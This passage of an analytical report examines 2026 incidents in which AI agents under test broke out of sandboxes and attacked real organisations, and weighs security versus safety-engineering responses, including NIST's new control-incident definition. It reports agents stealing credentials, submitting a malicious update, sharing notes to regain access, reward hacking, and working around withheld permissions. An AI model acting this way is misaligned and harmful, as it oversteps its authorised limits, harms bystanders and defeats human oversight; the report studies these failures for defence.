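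AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It ran hacking challenges 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to an open-source project, whose owner spotted the code and rejected it. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. It knows of no real-world harm.

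Agents went wrong in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, but in only about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic first reviewed. This roughly two-thousandfold difference can't be attributed to AISI's test alone, because the models and tasks differed and many of Anthropic's agents may never have had a working internet connection. Still, the figures suggest that a low rate across a company's tests is a poor guide to what its agents will do when they can reach the internet.

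### The case for an engineering failure

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says basic security practice would have prevented the OpenAI incident. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar similarly argues that the incident was mainly a failure of containment and that the outcome still depends on security fundamentals that are three decades old.

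Much of the evidence for this reading comes from OpenAI's own account. The company gave agents shared credentials and connected their supposedly isolated sandboxes to a server that could reach the internet. Staff saw warning signs in May and June and let the work continue. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

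The agents also benefited from other people's mistakes. Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open a service that let anyone run code, according to a statement by Modal's technology chief that Willison reproduced. The agents used that service as a base for the attack. But when one agent stole a Hugging Face server's credentials and tried to use them to read more of the company's secrets, Hugging Face's access rules blocked it.

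A writer for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy, not in its individual moves. That supports the view that defenders don't need new concepts, although an old defence can still fail against a faster attack. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A security team that would have caught a human intruder on Monday morning may be too late to stop agents that start on Saturday.

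Others call the incident a normal accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that complex, tightly connected systems can be expected to produce eventually. Like Khlaaf, they blame the system, but her view implies that competent engineers can prevent the next incident. If this was a normal accident, engineers can make such incidents rarer and less damaging, but some combination of small faults will eventually cause another.

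### The case for a model failure

An engineering failure explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Lee observed in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face to help it cheat on a benchmark* that nobody had asked the models to do it, "at least not explicitly".

The qualification matters, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something. Constellation Research reports the objection that neither company's models would have attacked anyone without prompting. But OpenAI told each agent to use a particular flaw in a particular program. That did not give the agents permission to break into anything else, and their own reasoning shows that they understood this limit.

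It seems unlikely that the OpenAI case was a publicity stunt, since Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published an account of it before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Some commentators suspected a stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its machine and changed the time that way, and the training process rewarded it for completing the task. OpenAI found that both this kind of probing and serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate, which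 are useful qualities when an agent's task is possible.

Anthropic judged its models' conduct misaligned too, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they did. That judgement is reasonable, but these cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's. Anthropic had given the models false information, and an agent that believes it is in a simulation has a much better excuse for attacking what it finds there. AISI's agents also had a partial excuse, since AISI hadn't explicitly told them what not to do online.

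The break-ins can be read as failures of both security and alignment. TechSpot quotes Anthropic conceding that there was a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned". OpenAI also drew separate lessons for security and alignment.

### Lee's view a year later

In 2025, Lee thought it didn't matter very much whether agents could scheme. He was much more worried by August 2026, when he wrote *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* for Understanding AI. He notes that critics had dismissed earlier experiments on misbehaving models as contrived, but that there have now been several real attacks nobody asked for. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, naturally encourages them to misbehave. Future models could become prone to lying, cheating and stealing, and their misconduct may become harder to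 detect.

The OpenAI incident exposed a weakness in his earlier proposal to use a fresh, disposable copy of the agent for each task. Deleting a copy achieves little if later copies can read what it wrote. OpenAI's agents were separate copies in separate sandboxes, but their notes outlasted them. The agent that started the July message board passed its research to a newer copy with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer copy then directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

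Lee's other safeguard, checking work before it takes effect, did better. In AISI's test, the project's owner stopped the malicious update by reading the code before deciding whether to accept it. Lee had also predicted that some organisations would supervise their agents badly, and leading AI developers were among the first examples.

### Would the usual controls have been enough?

The three questions for any incident give different answers for different steps:

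| Step | Did the access rules permit it? | Could a rule have stopped it and left the task possible? | Would a content classifier have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange notes | Yes | Yes: give each agent its own copy of the software packages | Probably not |
| OpenAI's agents get online and attack Hugging Face | No | The rule existed, but enforcement failed | Probably, along with the assigned hacking |
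| Claude models attack real organisations | Yes, by mistake | Yes: disconnect the internet | Probably, along with the assigned hacking |
| AISI's agents act against real people | Yes, on purpose | Perhaps: allow only certain sites | Probably, along with the assigned hacking |

Ordinary least privilege would not have prevented the July message board, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post to it with the minimum access needed to install a package. But OpenAI could have removed the shared service. It did so after the attack, and initially blocked all outgoing connections from these sandboxes as well. OpenAI (2026) says its stricter controls slowed research. Better enforcement was therefore feasible. Neither the OpenAI case nor Anthropic's is a good counterexample to the claim that access control suffices, though both are good evidence for the weak version.

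AISI's case is harder to dismiss because there was no faulty barrier to repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Limiting the agents to a list of permitted sites might have protected strangers, but it would also have stopped the agents from looking for information elsewhere, which may have been part of what AISI wanted to test.

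Content classifiers, by contrast, can block legitimate work. OpenAI reports that its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Using them would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the test, because the agents' assignment was to break into a program. Similarly, when Hugging Face tried to analyse its attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

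### Would better isolation end such incidents?

OpenAI's repairs in early July were a small test of whether the incidents were simply engineering failures that better sandboxes could end, and the result was discouraging. The company fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator control and restricted what they could request, but the agents found another way out within about a day after testing resumed. Because OpenAI had kept the shared service, this doesn't rule out isolation, but it does show that blocking known routes one at a time is a poor strategy against agents that are good at finding new ones.

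OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, on the assumption that any one may fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose a sandbox has three, and an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each. Its chance of getting past all three is one in a million, so among 20,000 agents the expected number of escapes is 0.02. If a better model raises the chance at each barrier to 10%, the expected number is 20. A safe margin can therefore disappear quickly as models improve. If agents can share what they learn, one escape may be enough for others to escape too.

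Removing an internet connection is more reliable than guarding it, and much training and testing can probably be done offline. But most of the agents that people want to deploy have to use the internet, so they can't be isolated this way.

If the models were also at fault, better isolation would reduce the harm but leave agents looking for ways around whatever blocks them. OpenAI's data fit this prediction. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, and agents were more likely to join the board when they had been reasoning for longer. The remedy would then also have to include training, and OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

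### Does this apply to ordinary agents?

The rates of misbehaviour in these tests almost certainly don't apply to ordinary agents. The developers and AISI had disabled safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of its attack, and it had given some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. Lee thinks publicly available models from OpenAI or Anthropic would almost certainly refuse requests to carry out similar attacks.

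OpenAI later tested how likely its models were to attack infrastructure outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the company's production harness and system prompt, the standing instructions it gives a model. This is encouraging, but the improvement depended at least partly on the model following its instructions. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined, but this safeguard also relies on a model's judgement, because it uses a second model to check risky tool calls.

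The blocked spreadsheet case is the best reason to think the problem isn't confined to hacking tests. The agent was doing an office task, and it responded to a missing file by attacking the server between it and the internet. Agents at work will often encounter missing files and blocked websites. Most will presumably report the problem or give up, but a company can't learn from these incidents how often its own agents will do something worse.

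Organisations also cannot choose whose agents try to break into their systems. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, and had to stop them with its own defences. OpenAI expects open-source models to match these agents' abilities soon, and Lee warns that people may easily strip the safeguards from such models.

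## Do security standards cover an authorised agent that does harm?

An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers has plainly caused a security incident. It is less clear what to call it when an agent harms its own user with access the user gave it. A version of this question came up in January 2026, when NIST asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login systems, and asked about "novel risks" that come from the model inside the agent. It listed three kinds:

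1. **Attacks on the model**, through prompt injection or through corrupted training data.
2. **Backdoors**, which are hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately built into a model.
3. **Uncompromised models** that still threaten security, for example by exploiting a loophole in their instructions or pursuing misaligned goals.

Attacks and backdoors require someone with bad intentions, but an uncompromised model can do harm without one. Harm that an agent does within its permissions therefore belongs in the category of uncompromised models. NIST also asked whether any established security practices might be wrong for agents, and whether fields outside AI and cybersecurity had useful lessons. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments.

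### An incident without an intruder

Anthropic argued in its comment that NIST's standards have no category for the harm an authorised agent does. The usual US definition of a cybersecurity incident comes from a 2014 federal law, and NIST uses it in SP 800-61, its guide to handling incidents. In Anthropic's account, the definition centres on events that occur "without lawful authority" and jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Roughly, confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, integrity means nobody has improperly changed it, and availability means people can get it when they need it.

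The agent without email access passed on a message through a calendar invitation. The user had given it access to the calendar, so it arguably acted with lawful authority. The message exposed no secrets and destroyed no data. The event therefore meets neither test, even if the user had withheld email to stop the agent from contacting people.

Anthropic finds the same gap in NIST's other documents. The guide to attacks on machine learning excludes failures that come from design flaws. The guide to misuse covers only deliberate misuse, and the guide to secure development covers only the stages before deployment. All seven sample incidents in SP 800-61 begin with "an attacker". An April 2024 draft of NIST's guide to generative AI listed misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour as a risk, but NIST dropped that language from the final version in July.

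The argument about authority is good, but Anthropic goes too far in saying that neither test fits its examples. The agent that deleted 1,460 emails instead of 40 clearly made information unavailable. The salary inference is debatable too. Anthropic sees no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent had permission to read every document. But researchers who study information flow would say that Dana's salary leaked, so security theory has a concept for this case even if the definition of an incident doesn't capture it.

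The second part of the federal definition, which Anthropic's comment doesn't discuss, counts violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies as incidents, with no separate test of lawful authority. A company could bring the calendar message under the definition by writing a policy against such workarounds. But it would have to anticipate the workaround or write a policy so general that people would disagree about what it forbids.

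According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also told NIST that the legal definition and SP 800-61 don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. They list Microsoft among the many organisations that want NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a parallel one. These positions are compatible, since Microsoft can want a better definition without wanting a new framework.

### A definition for agents that exceed their instructions

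NIST staff were already considering changes to SP 800-61 in May 2026. Nelson (2026) noted in a set of NIST slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that an attack in which AI is the victim or target fits the working definition of an incident. The remaining cases were those in which the AI is the cause.

In October, after the summer's break-ins, NIST and two other US agencies published a definition for such cases, which they call "SI control incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, explains that an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, controls or security measures that define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. Actions that an attacker causes through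 prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the definition can be tried on earlier cases:

| Case | Without lawful authority? | Harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many emails deleted | Arguably not | Yes | Doubtful: the agent misread an instruction |
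| Message in a calendar invitation | Arguably not | No | Perhaps, if the user withheld email to prevent contact |
| Dana's salary worked out | Arguably not | Disputed | Doubtful: the manager asked for the figures |
| Experiment secretly altered | Unclear: the agent had permission to edit | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The new definition works best when an agent defies its operator. It is less useful when the agent carries out one person's request in a way that another person would object to, which may be the more common problem in an office.

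The word "implicit" counts against the reduction claim. Software can enforce only rules that someone has expressed in a form it can check, and the agencies have accepted that an agent can also violate a policy nobody wrote down. However, in the same document they recommend least privilege and strict lists of permitted network destinations, and they tell organisations to expect agents to find the gaps in these controls. This advice is close to the weak version of the claim.

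In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote for AI developers and left out the organisations that the developers' agents attack. The complaint about the document's audience is fair, but Hugging Face could already have used the ordinary definition, because agents had broken into its servers without authority.

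NIST may extend SP 800-61, its main guide to security incidents, to cover harm that involves no breach of security. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update the guide for AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm.

### The case for keeping the existing frameworks

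The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told NIST that existing security frameworks and consumer protection laws already provide a baseline for agents. It wants governments to pass new laws only where they can identify a gap in current law. Its members would bear the cost of new rules, but the advice is reasonable, because a company that lets its agent cheat customers can be liable without an agent-specific law.

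CCIA is conservative about law, but it doesn't think familiar controls are enough. It asks for both fixed limits and "reasoning-based defenses", just as a car needs seatbelts and brakes but also a driver who notices hazards. For an agent, this includes training the model to tell a user's instructions from malicious ones. The strong version of the reduction claim implies that this kind of judgement is unnecessary, so CCIA rejects it.

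On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies also place agents within established security frameworks, but only two of their five groups of risks, privileges and configuration, are mainly about access. The other three are behaviour, the structure of systems with many connected parts, and accountability.

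The behaviour group includes agents that exploit loopholes in their goals, mislead people to avoid being shut down, or develop unexpected abilities. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved list, and testing during training for attempts to exploit loopholes. These are substantial additions to a security framework, because an ordinary program has no objectives that could drift.

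In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the behaviour category to a real case. A user had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to ABC News, the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. The directorate called this an example of goal misalignment. That is a fair description of the agent, but the gym's software should never have let one customer remove another. A basic access rule would have prevented the removal, which was the worst of the harm, so the case doesn't show that access control is insufficient.

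NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents pose new threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but need adaptation.

The agreement about novelty is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NIST asked for threats "unique" to agents. People who saw nothing new had less reason to write, and many who did write sell security products. The agreement about old principles has a similar weakness, because NIST also asked which existing cybersecurity practices were most relevant to agents and whether any might not suit them. "Adaptation" could also mean either a longer checklist or a different way of thinking about harm, so people who disagree about the reduction claim could still agree that adaptation is needed.

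### Borrowing from cars, aircraft and reactors

Researchers at Princeton University considered NIST's question about other fields. They argue that the ideas security lacks already exist in safety engineering, which deals with machines that can kill people even without an attacker. They drew the four properties in their reliability study (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from standards for aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and industrial plants.

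The car standard ISO/PAS 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), best fits harm that an agent does within its permissions. It addresses systems that behave unsafely even though every component works as designed.

Suppose the software in a car with automatic braking misidentifies the shadow of a bridge as a stopped lorry. The car brakes hard, and the driver behind hits it. The camera recorded the scene accurately, the software processed the image as its developers had built it to, and the brakes worked. A mechanic would find nothing to replace and a security team would find no intruder, because the fault lies in a design that can't handle that shadow.

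Under this approach, engineers distinguish the unsafe driving situations they know about from those they don't. They deal with known ones by improving the design or limiting where the function operates. They also have to look for unknown ones by testing the car in varied conditions, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Access control includes no such search. An administrator can forbid the calendar workaround after hearing about it, but can't estimate from the access rules how many other workarounds remain.

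The other standards add ways to decide how much risk is tolerable. IEC 61508, the industrial standard, requires more rigorous development and lower failure rates where a failure would do more damage. Nuclear engineers estimate the probability and severity of each failure, and they often prefer a system that fails in known ways to one that fails less often but unpredictably. Access rules can't encode this preference because they only allow or refuse actions.

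### Finding the rule for the uptime agent

The Five Eyes agencies also recommend safety engineering. They point to System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), arguing that risks often come from interactions between parts that are not themselves flawed. An analyst using STPA lists the actions a controller can take and asks whether it could be dangerous to take each one, fail to take it, take it at the wrong time, or continue it for too long.

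This helps with the uptime agent, which switched off security updates because they caused reboots. Postponing an update can be sensible, but postponing it for too long is dangerous. This suggests a rule that ordinary software can enforce: the agent may postpone any update once, for up to seven days, and needs a person's approval to postpone it again.

In this example, access control enforces the rule, but the analyst needed a method from safety engineering to find it. Defenders of the reduction claim could therefore be right that access control is enough for this task but wrong that security already has all the concepts it needs.

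The refund agent is harder for security standards to cover. No rule about tickets can ensure that it treats the same hospital letter the same way each time. The airline has to measure how often the agent's decisions vary and decide whether it can accept that rate. If agents need this kind of measurement and a tolerable limit, the strong version of the claim that content moderation and access control are enough is false, even though both methods are old.

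The security field has begun to adopt these methods. STPA already has a version for security, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends it. But defending the reduction claim on this basis requires a broader meaning of "security" than the original one, because the claim was that ordinary access control would handle every improper action.

### Where the borrowed ideas fit badly

Safety engineering may not be practical for agents at the reliability that dangerous work requires. If an agent fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance that it passes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit L, testers need about 3/L runs without a failure. That is about 3,000 runs for 99.9% reliability and about 300,000 for 99.999%. The Princeton researchers recommend retesting at regular intervals, because developers often update their models, which can change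 an agent's reliability.

The aircraft software standard, DO-178C, is an even worse fit. The Princeton researchers say it requires software to be deterministic, giving the same output under the same conditions, and their results show that agents don't behave this way. Applied strictly, the standard would keep agents out of the cockpit. The car standard requires a description of the system's purpose, which is easy to write for automatic braking but hard for an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

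These methods also depend on a system behaving in tests as it will in use. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to run cleaner when they detected an emissions test, but an agent can change its behaviour without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no line of code to remove. Testers usually put an agent in an imitation of its workplace, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, and a capable agent may notice the difference.
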